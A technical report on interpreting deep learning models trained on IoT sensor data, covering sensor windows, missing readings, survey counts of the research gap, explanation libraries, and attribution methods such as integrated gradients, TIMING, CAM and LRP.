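# Interpreting deep learning models trained on IoT sensor data

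## Sensor data, the models trained on it, and what counts as an explanation

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with sensors that send their readings over a network, such as fitness watches, electricity meters and vibration sensors on factory pumps. Deep neural networks can use these readings to tell running from cycling or to warn of a worn bearing. They pass the readings through many layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those layers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A trained network contains thousands or millions of these numbers, and few of them mean anything to an engineer who looks at them. Interpreting the network means finding out which parts of the readings its outputs depend on, and how.

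One practical reason to interpret these models is that readings from IoT sensors are often incomplete or wrong. Kök, Okay and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* that explanations help engineers find and fix the resulting errors.

### From readings to windows

A sensor measures a physical quantity at regular intervals. The sampling rate, in hertz (Hz), is the number of measurements per second, and a channel is one stream of measurements. A three-axis accelerometer measures acceleration along three perpendicular axes and produces three channels. A three-axis gyroscope, which measures the speed of rotation about the same axes, adds three more. Most networks take an input of fixed size, so developers cut the streams into windows, fixed-length segments spanning all channels. A window with $T$ time steps and $C$ channels is a matrix $X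 \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times C}$, whose entry $x_{t,c}$ is the reading of channel $c$ at step $t$.

Neighbouring windows usually overlap. Huang and Baccelli (2025), in *TinyDéjàVu*, define the stride $s$ as the number of steps between the starts of consecutive windows. Window $k$ then holds the readings from steps $(k-1)s+1$ to $(k-1)s+T$, and the overlap rate is $1 - s/T$.

The example throughout is a hypothetical wearable with a three-axis accelerometer and a three-axis gyroscope, both sampled at 50 Hz. Each window lasts 2.56 seconds and holds 128 time steps of 6 channels, or 768 numbers. The stride is 64 steps, so a new window starts every 1.28 seconds and consecutive windows overlap by 50%. Except at the beginning and end of a recording, every reading belongs to two windows, and an explanation method can give it a different score in each.

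*Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, uses these same sensors, sampling rate, window length and overlap. It contains recordings of 30 volunteers who wore a smartphone at the waist during six activities, including walking, climbing stairs and lying down. It also includes three channels of body acceleration, computed by filtering out the slow component of the acceleration, which comes from gravity.

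The form of the useful evidence in a window depends on the activity. In *TransfHAR*, Bradshaw, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort wrist activities by the form of their signal. Gravity dominates the signal of sitting and standing, which drifts only slowly. Walking and running are almost periodic, with one dominant frequency, whereas chopping and typing produce irregular bursts. The steps of a recipe also look like irregular bursts within a window, and a model can tell them apart only with the help of what came before and after. The evidence for sitting may therefore be a constant level over all 128 time steps, and the evidence for walking may be a rhythm, neither of which is visible in a single time step.

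Developers choose the length of the window, and their choice affects accuracy. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (2026) compared three lengths in tests on people who were not in the training data. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a classical classifier without neural layers, rose from 68.8% at 2 seconds to 77.5% at 5 seconds and 82.2% at 10 seconds. Longer windows probably help because they contain whole movements. *Signature-Based Feature Learning for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) points out that a walking step may begin in one short window and end in the next. But longer windows also delay the output, and developers balance accuracy against delay differently. The literature review in *HARENA* (Burzer, King and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of activity-recognition networks, lists windows of 1.28, 4 and 5.12 seconds for the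 same dataset. An explanation of a single output can only refer to readings inside that output's window.

Sensor data goes through several preparation steps before it reaches the network. The software of Burzer and colleagues splits a recording wherever the activity changes or a long gap occurs. It brings sensors with different rates onto one timeline, fills missing values by interpolation and cuts the data into windows. It then standardises each channel by subtracting the channel's mean $\mu_c$ in the training data from every reading and dividing the result by the channel's standard deviation $\sigma_c$, which gives $(x_{t,c}-\mu_c)/\sigma_c$. A zero then stands for the channel's average value. On an accelerometer axis that usually points downwards, the average is close to the pull of gravity, so a zero there does not mean that the sensor measured nothing. This matters for every explanation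 method that replaces readings with a "neutral" value.

### Missing and unreliable readings

Gaps are normal in long recordings. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) found no complete record among 1.6 million day-long recordings from wearables, each with 26 features per minute. The average record lacked 49% of its values, even after the researchers discarded records that lacked more than 80%. Gaps arise when the device switches a sensor off to save power, the wearer takes the device off, or software deletes impossible values. Models with windows of a few seconds largely avoid the problem because developers can discard incomplete windows.

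The pattern of the gaps matters as well as their number. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) distinguishes the loss of isolated readings, of a stretch of time, of one axis, of one type of sensor at a body position, and of a whole sensor unit. If a unit's battery runs out and 30% of the input is lost, the effect differs from losing 30% of the readings at random, because neighbouring readings still show how the person was moving when the gaps are random.

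Most systems fill gaps in a window of readings with estimates before the network receives it. Fan and colleagues object that nobody can observe the errors in these estimates once the system is in use. Their network also takes a second matrix, with a 1 for each reading that exists and a 0 for each that is missing, because zero is also a valid standardised reading. Filling gaps can also affect explanations, since an attribution method may give its highest score to an estimate instead of a sensor reading.

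The readings that do arrive are noisy. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Deep Learning for IoT Time Series*, trace the noise to cheap sensors, unrelated events nearby and transmission errors. They add that the statistics of IoT data change over time and that devices close to each other produce correlated readings. This correlation makes a model harder to explain, because if two channels carry the same information, a network can rely on either, and we cannot tell from the data alone which one it uses.

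### What the networks do with a window

A convolutional network slides small filters along the time axis. A filter that covers $K$ steps has one weight for each step and channel, and at position $t$ it computes

$$y_t = b + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{k,c}\,x_{t-k,c}.$$

With $K=5$, the filter covers a tenth of a second of the wearable's signal. Its weights stay the same at every position, so it responds to the jolt of a footfall wherever in the window it occurs. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they cover longer stretches of the signal. A pooling step summarises the responses over time, and a final layer computes one score per activity. This design still performs well. Burzer and colleagues tested 16 network designs on 29 datasets, and the oldest, a convolutional network from 2015, came first overall, with eight others within 2.5 points of its score.

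A recurrent network reads the window one step at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (Pagliaro and Anzalone, 2026) gives the basic rule as $h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + b)$, where $x_t$ holds the six readings at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state, $W$, $U$ and $b$ are learned, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. After step 128, the last state goes to the output layer. Basic recurrent networks learn well from about the last five steps but poorly from fifty steps back, because the training signal tends to shrink as it travels back through many updates. For the wearable, fifty steps is one second, or roughly one walking cycle. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) of 1997 reduces this problem with gates, which are learned controls on what the state keeps, drops and passes on. Many activity-recognition systems place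 recurrent layers on top of convolutional ones.

A transformer processes all parts of the window together. It first turns the input into a list of tokens, each a short piece of the signal in the form of a vector. Bradshaw and colleagues use a window with exactly the wearable's dimensions and cut each channel into 32 pieces of four readings, which makes 192 tokens. The network adds to each token a code for its time and its axis, since the method has no built-in notion of order. From every token it then computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them by the attention formula

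$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each token thus receives a weighted average of all the values, and the weights, which add up to one, depend on how well its query matches each key. The network of Bradshaw and colleagues does this six times in parallel in each of 12 layers, so that a single window gives rise to 72 tables of 192 by 192 weights. It is tempting to read such a table as an explanation, but Pagliaro and Anzalone note that researchers dispute whether attention weights reflect the reasons for an output.

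High test accuracy does not show what a network has learned. In Burzer and colleagues' benchmark, the score fell by a median of 15 points on people absent from the training data, about three times the typical difference between designs. A plausible explanation is that the networks rely partly on a person's habits of movement or how they wear the device, but the score alone is not enough to check this.

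### What the models are for

Most work on sensor data addresses one of four tasks. These differ in what the model outputs, and therefore in what an explanation must cover.

| Task | Output for one window | What an explanation accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | One score per activity | The score of the chosen activity |
| Fault diagnosis | One score per machine condition | The score of the reported fault |
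| Forecasting | Future values of one or more channels | One future value, or a summary of several |
| Anomaly detection | A score for how unusual the window is | The size of that score |

Most explanation methods for time series address classification tasks, such as activity recognition and fault diagnosis. In forecasting, the analyst must also choose which output to explain, because a model that predicts the next 50 steps of six channels produces 300 numbers at once.

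Anomaly detection often works without labelled examples of faults. Commonly, a network learns to reconstruct normal windows of sensor data, and the system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. The error depends on the window both through the network's reconstruction and through the original readings it is compared with, and an explanation method made for class scores does not automatically handle both. Liu and colleagues distinguish single outlying points from unusual subsequences, in which each reading may lie within its normal range. An explanation that marks individual readings suits outlying points much better than unusual subsequences.

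### Physical signals and traffic tables

Research on IoT security often uses records of the traffic that devices send over the network instead. These records typically form a table with one row per connection and columns such as duration, number of bytes and protocol. Traffic can also form time series. Liu and colleagues describe series in which automatic updates recur almost periodically, while human actions, such as watching a surveillance video, cause rare bursts.

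This difference affects what form an explanation can take. A column like "number of bytes" means the same thing in every row, so a ranking of columns gives a security analyst something to act on. Time step 57 of the gyroscope's second axis has no fixed meaning, because a window can start at any point in a stride. If the window had started 0.2 seconds earlier, the same movement would appear ten steps later in the matrix. What follows is mainly about physical signals, and a good result on traffic tables is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

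### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a certain output, in terms that a person can examine. The most common form is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For one window of data from the wearable, a method may return 768 scores, which can be plotted over time and channels as a saliency map. Explanations can also use larger units. *ShapeX* (2025) cites a survey that groups explanation methods for time series by whether they refer to time points, subsequences or whole instances, such as a similar window from the training data.

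A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and doesn't change the model. Explanations can also be built into the model, as in a network that classifies a window of sensor data by its similarity to a few characteristic shapes. Engineers can apply post-hoc methods to a network that is already in use, but the explanation is a separate calculation and may be wrong about the network. It is unclear exactly where built-in explanation begins. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), some authors call all models with built-in explanations inherently interpretable, while the survey uses the term only for models that are understandable without special design.

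Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reason for one output, such as the label "walking upstairs" for a particular window. A global explanation describes what the network uses to recognise stair climbing in general. *L2GTX* (2026) reports that most work on time-series classifiers is local and that global methods remain few. Averaging many saliency maps does not easily produce a global explanation, because footfalls occur at different positions in different windows and the average blurs them.

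Finally, some methods work only on certain types of model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a kind that works only on neural networks and other models with gradients, where a gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input. A model-agnostic method only needs to submit inputs and record outputs, so it also works on a device whose manufacturer keeps the network secret. But it takes more computing time. Changing the wearable's readings one by one, for example, takes 768 runs of the network for a single window. These distinctions can be combined freely, so a method that blanks out part of a signal and records the change in the output is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic.

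Researchers do not agree on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean. Kök and colleagues define explainability as the ability to provide information about a model's inner workings and interpretability as the ability to make a model or its predictions understandable to people, and they note that the literature treats the corresponding fields as one. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) uses "explainability" for post-hoc methods and "interpretability" for built-in ones, whereas *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* applies "interpretability" to both. This report uses "interpretability" for how far people can understand a model, by any means, and "explanation" for a particular account of the model's behaviour. It uses "explainability" only in titles and when describing other authors' categories.

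An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model uses, and an explanation can look convincing without being faithful. Faithfulness also matters for security, where the concern is adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. For example, a network might label a window of walking data as sitting after changes too small to notice in a plot.

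## How large the research gap is and why it exists

In their 2022 survey, Kök and colleagues wrote that researchers had put too little effort into explaining the models used in the IoT, and they repeated this in the 2023 journal version. They did not compare the number of papers with that of any other field, but the studies they collected can be used for a narrower check by counting how many explain a deep network that works on sensor signals.

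### What the survey of IoT studies contains

For the journal version, Kök and colleagues searched three digital libraries for terms such as "XAI in IoT" (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence). They excluded papers that were not peer-reviewed, lacked a solid evaluation, or were not directly related to the IoT. They chose 45 of the remaining papers, citing limited space, so that number does not measure the size of the literature. Their method could also leave out a paper on accelerometer data just because its authors never mention the IoT.

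The 2022 preprint by Kök and colleagues has two tables that list 37 studies by field of use, model, explanation method and type of input. They label the input of five studies as time series. Two of the five use random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and the other three use deep networks. One of these three is a detector of cyber-attacks on industrial networks, which takes fixed windows of data from a gas pipeline. Its developers explain it with LIME, which imitates the network near one input with a simpler model. The second is also an attack detector and consists of several LSTMs, with a decision tree that combines and explains their outputs. The third study uses Integrated Gradients to explain a convolutional network applied to recordings of a valve from the Space Shuttle. This method adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the actual input.

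Most of the other studies concern different models or different data. The categories below overlap.

| Studies in the preprint | Number out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Time-series input, deep network | 3 |
| Time-series input, other model | 2 |
| Images as input | 10 |
| Decision trees or collections of them, alone or with other models | 14 |
| Finance | 4 |
| Security, mostly attacks on networks or traffic classification | 7 |

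Some entries have little to do with sensors. The finance studies cover credit scores, insurance customers and share prices, and one robotics study uses screenshots of the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

The count of three is somewhat too low because of how the tables label the studies. Two studies that use sensor signals, from bearing vibration and the electrical activity of muscles, are labelled "pictorial", presumably because the researchers turned the signals into images. A third, labelled "numerical", forecasts a household's electricity consumption. Including these three studies raises the count to six. Two borderline cases, a biosensor made of living cells and a model factory, would raise it to eight, or about a fifth of the studies.

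The journal version adds eight studies, but six are about security, and five of those deal with network intrusion or botnets (groups of hijacked devices). We can learn little about physical signals from results on traffic tables (see the previous section). Work on deep networks for sensor signals was therefore scarce among studies presented as IoT research. We cannot tell from the survey how much similar work existed under other names, such as activity recognition or time-series classification.

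### What the available software can do

A more recent review, *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026), counts software instead of papers. The researchers looked for libraries that explain time-series classifiers or evaluate such explanations. On 5 December 2025 they ran five queries on GitHub and got 750 results, of which 589 remained after they removed duplicates. Dropping repositories with fewer than four stars and fewer than four forks, both signs of interest from other users, left 115. They checked these by hand and kept six libraries, excluding repositories that did not claim to support time series, offered too few methods and metrics, did not install as a Python package or lacked adequate documentation.

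The six libraries contain 51 different explanation methods, 16 of which were developed for time series. The proportion varies greatly by type of method, according to a tally of the review's appendix.

| Type of method | Methods | Developed for time series |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 25 | 2 |
| Perturbation-based (change or hide parts of the input) | 16 | 6 |
| Counterfactual (find a similar input with a different output) | 4 | 4 |
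| Other | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 16 |

One likely reason for this pattern is that a gradient exists for any numerical input, so a method developed for photographs runs on a window of sensor data without modification. To use methods that change the input, developers must decide what a realistic change to a signal looks like, and image research has no ready answer. The 35 general methods may still work well on time series, but Peter and colleagues note that developers often do not check whether they do.

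Only one of the 51 methods, DFT-LRP, can assign scores to frequencies as well as time steps. This is a serious limitation for sensor data, where the evidence for walking or a worn bearing is often a repeating pattern. DFT-LRP was also designed for a single channel, whereas the wearable from the previous section has six. Peter and colleagues point out that other explanation methods could use the same Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies.

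The libraries also include 52 evaluation metrics, formulas that rate the quality of an explanation. Of these, 44 can run on time series, six work only on images, and two were developed for time series. Those two compare an explanation with a mask that marks the informative readings, so they require ground truth, meaning that someone must already know which readings are informative. None of the 52 was developed for explanations in terms of frequency.

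Quantus is the most popular library, but time_interpret is better suited to sensor data. Quantus has 631 stars and offers 26 methods and 36 metrics, none of them specific to time series. time_interpret has only 71 stars, but it includes nine methods for time series and both of the metrics specific to time series. Integrated Gradients gave clearly different explanations in two of the six libraries, so the choice of library can matter even when the method is the same.

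These numbers cover only what an engineer can easily install, and researchers have invented more than that. Peter and colleagues mention methods and metrics that none of the six libraries contains, such as PAX-TS, a 2025 method for explaining forecasts. They searched only GitHub, and their filter excluded code that offers only one method, as code published with a single paper usually does. Their review is also limited to classification, and they believe that explanations for forecasting and anomaly detection have been studied even less.

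### A shortage of papers or of suitable methods

The literature has grown since Kök and colleagues first made their claim, and it is hard to maintain in 2026 that few people work on explaining time-series models. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart Cities* (2023) covers a related field, and Eren, Yıldırım Okay and Özdemir (2024), in *Unveiling anomalies*, survey explanations for anomaly detection in the IoT. Peter and colleagues found six libraries with explicit support for time series, whereas an earlier survey they cite found only one in 2022. New methods include DFT-LRP in 2024 and PAX-TS in 2025.

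Few methods both suit sensor data and have passed tests on it. A suitable method has to handle the order of the readings, rhythms, channels that measure different quantities, and the gaps that are normal in long recordings. Peter and colleagues list 16 methods for time series among their 51, but they do not classify methods by how they handle missing readings, so 16 is an upper limit on how many were designed with all these properties in mind. A good test would compare explanations with known answers on real recordings, and the libraries provide no data for that. More papers that apply image methods to vibration signals would do little to reduce this shortage.

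The European Union's AI Act adds a practical reason to close the gap. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems and interpret their outputs. The Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Signals that people cannot read

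One cause of the gap is that people can check an explanation of an image much more easily than an explanation of a signal. If a network labels a photograph as a cat and the saliency map highlights the ears, anyone can see that the explanation is at least plausible. If the map for a window of walking data highlights steps 40 to 46 of the gyroscope's second axis, most people cannot tell whether that makes sense.

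Peter and colleagues illustrate the problem with recordings of the spoken word "nine". They trained a network on part of a set of 1,200 recordings to distinguish female from male speakers, and it classified all the test recordings correctly. They then used DFT-LRP to explain its output for one female and one male recording. When the scores were plotted over time, the high ones were scattered across the peaks of the signal in no recognisable pattern. When they were plotted over frequency, the highest ones fell within the usual range of the speaker's basic pitch, which is 165 to 255 Hz for women and 90 to 155 Hz for men. The model and the input were the same in both cases, but only the frequency plot could be compared with existing knowledge. Two recordings are too few to show how often this works.

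People can read some signals without such a conversion. Cardiologists recognise certain heart conditions from the shape of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity from several positions on the body. One such condition produces a characteristic "M" shape in one of the channels. Experts on rotating machines may similarly recognise the impacts of a damaged bearing. The difficulty therefore depends on the signal and who looks at it. However, many IoT sensors produce signals that nobody has been trained to read, and their users are often not experts.

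### Methods and tests from image research

Peter and colleagues observe that researchers developed and tested most explanation methods on images. These methods can apply directly to sensor data if it is converted into images and used to train an image network. Djenouri and colleagues (2022) did this in *When explainable AI meets IoT applications for supervised learning*. They converted readings from different sensors with a technique called the Gramian angular field and trained VGG16, a well-known image network, on the result.

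In its most common form, the Gramian angular field first rescales the readings of a channel to the range from −1 to 1. It then converts each rescaled reading $\tilde{x}_i$ into an angle $\phi_i = \arccos(\tilde{x}_i)$ and fills an image with the values

$$G_{i,j} = \cos(\phi_i + \phi_j).$$

The pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ combines the readings at two different times. For one channel of the wearable, 128 readings become an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 values. The image can help a network that is good at finding visual patterns, because a regular rhythm in the signal produces a regular texture.

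The explanation becomes harder to interpret, though. A saliency map of the image scores pairs of time steps, and each reading affects a full row and a full column, which together contain 255 pixels. To find when the important movement happened, an engineer has to convert the pixel scores back into scores for time steps. The engineer can add up the rows or read off the diagonal, and the two methods can give different answers. Turning the readings into an image can also remove information. For example, if the developer rescales each window separately, the constant level that identifies sitting disappears before the network receives the data.

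Djenouri and colleagues report that their method is faster and more accurate than the baselines on two IoT datasets. These results support using image networks for classification, but speed and accuracy don't measure whether an explanation is correct.

Borrowed metrics can cause problems even when the data stays in its original form. Some treat each part of the input as if it mattered independently. A typical test removes the readings that the explanation scored highest and measures how much the output changes. At 50 Hz, neighbouring readings are often almost the same, so removing one may have little effect even if the stretch as a whole is decisive, and a good explanation can then get a poor rating. Tests that alter frequencies have a different problem, because a small change to one frequency can affect every reading in the window.

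Saliency maps also cannot show that two channels matter in combination. A jolt in acceleration might indicate a fall only if the wearable rotates at the same moment or shortly afterwards. A map can highlight both events, but it looks the same whether the network needs the combination or treats each event as separate evidence. Peter and colleagues write that gradient-based methods cannot reveal such dependencies, while perturbation-based methods can but require more computation.

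### Ground truth, hardware and privacy

Real sensor recordings rarely come with ground truth for explanations. A window may be labelled "walking", but the label does not identify which of the 768 readings show it. In an image, by contrast, a person can outline the labelled object. Only two of the six libraries in the review include datasets in which the informative parts are known, and all of these datasets are artificial. Developers can use them to test a new method, but its value for a real pump or watch remains uncertain.

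The evidence that hardware limits research on explanations is weaker. Kök and colleagues argue that AI is hard to run on small IoT devices because it needs a lot of data and computing power, and explanations that run the network hundreds of times add to the computing load. They also argue that if explanations show which gases matter for an air-quality forecast, the operator can install fewer sensors and extend the life of the devices. These arguments are plausible, but Kök and colleagues did not measure how often limited hardware prevents people from using an explanation method.

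Privacy restricts both research and use. Recordings from wearables and homes reveal a lot about people, so the organisations or individuals holding them may be unable to share them with researchers. One of the two clinical datasets in time_interpret, for instance, is not openly accessible. Sending raw readings from a system in use to a central server for explanation creates a similar problem. Kök and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which devices or local servers train a shared model without passing on their raw data. Local servers would explain individual outputs, and a central server would combine the results into a global explanation. One study in their survey describes a system that does part of this. It uses computers close to the machines to detect anomalies in industrial control systems, trains its model by federated learning, and explains the alarms with SHAP, an attribution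 method based on game theory.

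## Attribution from gradients, in time and in frequency

Almost half of the 51 explanation methods that Peter and colleagues counted use gradients, partly because gradients are fast to compute. Deep-learning software computes them in a backward pass, which works through the layers from the output to the input. One pass gives the gradients for all 768 readings in the wearable's window, which is much faster than changing the readings one by one.

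### The gradient and gradient times input

Let $F(x)$ be the network's output for the class that we want to explain, such as the probability of walking. The simplest attribution is the size of the gradient,

$$S_{t,c} = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\right|.$$

Gradient attribution measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when a sensor reading changes slightly. The engineer needs access to the model's internals, and the model must be differentiable, which rules out decision trees.

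A reading can contribute a lot to the output even if the output is not sensitive to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets a score of 0, even though it is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. This problem is called saturation, and confident classifiers have it too. If a network gives a window a 99.9% probability of walking, small changes to any reading hardly affect that probability, and the saliency map may show little except noise. Explaining the class score instead of the probability computed from it helps, but layers inside the network can also saturate.

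Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the reading itself:

$$x_{t,c}\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_{t,c}}.$$

In a linear model, which adds up weighted readings, these products are the exact contributions. In the saturation example the result is $2 \times 0 = 0$, so the method fails there as well. It also always gives a reading of zero a score of zero, which is a problem for sensor data because standardisation makes zero the channel's average. If the readings stay close to their averages while someone stands still, the network may use those values to identify standing, but gradient times input gives them scores near zero.

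### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, solves the saturation problem by comparing the input with a baseline. A baseline $x'$ is a reference input that stands for "no information", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

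$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,c}(x) = (x_{t,c}-x'_{t,c})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\,d\alpha.$$

In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the path to $x=2$ runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path, up to $\alpha = 0.5$, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in output, $f(2)-f(0)=1$.

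The scores always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, however many inputs there are, a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their layers are arranged differently. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs a backward pass.

Engineers can use completeness to check their software. If a library's scores do not add up to roughly $F(x)-F(x')$, either the sum has too few steps or the code computes something other than integrated gradients. This check is useful because libraries can disagree. Peter and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the same electrocardiogram network in two libraries, with a zero baseline and 50 steps in both. Across 443 test recordings, the mean rank correlation between the two libraries' scores was −0.14, so they did not even roughly agree on which readings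 mattered. In the example shown, only one library highlighted the "M" shape that cardiologists look for.

The baseline is the method's main weakness on signals. Developers usually set it to zero, but zero readings often carry information. *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) gives the example of electricity consumption. In the original data, zero means a device is off. Subtracting each recording's mean turns "off" into a negative number, so attribution maps can highlight stretches in which the device used no power.

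For the wearable, a window of zeros describes a device that lies perfectly still in an average orientation. Suppose the network gives this window a 90% probability of standing and gives a real window of standing 97%. The scores for the real window then add up to only 0.07, the difference between the two probabilities, so most of the evidence for standing is missing from the map. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output close to zero, which is difficult here because the probabilities of all activities must add up to one. The next section compares ways to choose a baseline.

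Integrated gradients can also divide credit unevenly between channels that the network needs together. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Suppose a fall detector applies this function to a jolt of strength 1 and a rotation of strength 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. The jolt stays smaller than the rotation along the path from the baseline, so it gets the full score of 1 and the rotation gets 0, even though the output would be 0 without the rotation. A method based on game theory would give each input ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

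### A variant that breaks up the signal

On a straight path from zero, all readings grow by the same factor. Halfway along, a window of walking data has half its amplitude but the same rhythm. *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) objects that the gradients never show what happens when the pattern over time breaks up, and that the shrunken signals may be unlike anything in the training data.

Their method keeps some stretches of the signal at full size while the rest shrinks to zero. A mask $M$ holds a 1 for each reading that shrinks and a 0 for each reading that stays. With $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the path becomes

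$$x_\alpha = \alpha\,(M\odot x) + (1-M)\odot x.$$

The score of a reading is its average over random masks in which that reading shrinks:

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,c}(x) = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\,x_{t,c}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x_\alpha)}{\partial x_{t,c}}\,d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,c}=1\right].$$

The masks consist of continuous segments, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps each. The software draws a new mask at each point of the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for many masks, so an explanation takes about 0.04 seconds. However, this sacrifices completeness: the scores no longer add up to a known total, so engineers can't use the check described above.

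Jang and colleagues compared TIMING with 13 other methods, using their own metric, which removes the highest-scored readings one at a time and adds up the size of every change in the output. Older metrics remove all these readings together, so evidence for and against a class can cancel out. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors, when zeros replace the removed readings.

| Data | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
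|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (predicting death), 50 readings removed | 0.342 ± 0.021 | 0.366 ± 0.021 |
| Physical activity from wearables, 10% removed | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.602 ± 0.033 |
| Boiler sensors, 10% removed | 0.752 ± 0.013 | 1.578 ± 0.085 |

TIMING had the highest score on all six real datasets, but the improvement on wearable data was smaller than the standard error. On the hospital records, a version of TIMING that masks single readings at random scored 0.354, so about half of the improvement there did not depend on keeping segments together.

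The ranking changed on artificial data in which the informative readings are known. On one such dataset, TIMING scored 0.434 on a measure of how many informative readings a method finds, while ContraLSP, which learns a mask for the input, scored 0.851. Jang and colleagues reply that a network does not have to use the readings that generated the label. This is fair, but it leaves results on their own metric as the main evidence for TIMING. For sensor data, TIMING seems to improve modestly on integrated gradients, by an amount that depends heavily on the dataset.

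### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of individual readings. It requires a network in which this layer is followed only by an average over time and a linear layer. If $A_k(t)$ is the response of filter $k$ at position $t$, and the layer has $T'$ positions, such a network computes the score of class $c$ as

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} A_k(t).$$

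CAM leaves out the average over time, which gives one value per position:

$$M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c\,A_k(t).$$

Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by replacing the weights $w_k^c$ with average gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_k(t)}, \qquad L_c(t) = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c\,A_k(t)\Big).$$

In a network compatible with CAM, each gradient equals $w_k^c/T'$, so the CAM and Grad-CAM maps have the same shape wherever they are positive. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it does not show evidence against the class.

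Both methods lose detail that matters for sensor data. The first layer of the wearable's network already mixes all six channels, so the map cannot show whether the accelerometer or the gyroscope mattered. The map is also coarse. If pooling halves the time axis three times, the 128 time steps become 16 positions that are 0.16 seconds apart, and each position depends on more than 0.16 seconds of signal. The map can therefore locate a fall within a window, but not the part of the impact that the network responded to.

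### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, a neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, usually its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes 0.75 and 0.25 down to their sources. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

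LRP needs all the network's weights and activations, plus a suitable rule for each type of layer, and the choice of rule affects the result. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023), which studies speech recordings, uses one rule for convolutional layers and another for the layers after them. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

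Signals that swing around zero can make the division unstable. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, so a relevance of 1 becomes scores of 30 and −29. Common rules limit this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but doing so loses some relevance.

The methods differ in the access they need, the time they take and the detail of their maps.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Backward passes | Scores for one window of the wearable |
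|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Gradients | 1 | 768 |
| Integrated gradients, TIMING | Gradients | Often 20 to 300 | 768 |
| CAM | Average pooling and a linear layer at the end | None | One per position in the last convolutional layer |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer and gradients | 1 | One per position in that layer |
| LRP | All weights and activations, and a rule per layer type | 1 | 768 |

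### Attention weights

Transformers already compute attention weights for every window, so using them as an explanation requires no extra computation. But they are not attributions, because they do not measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

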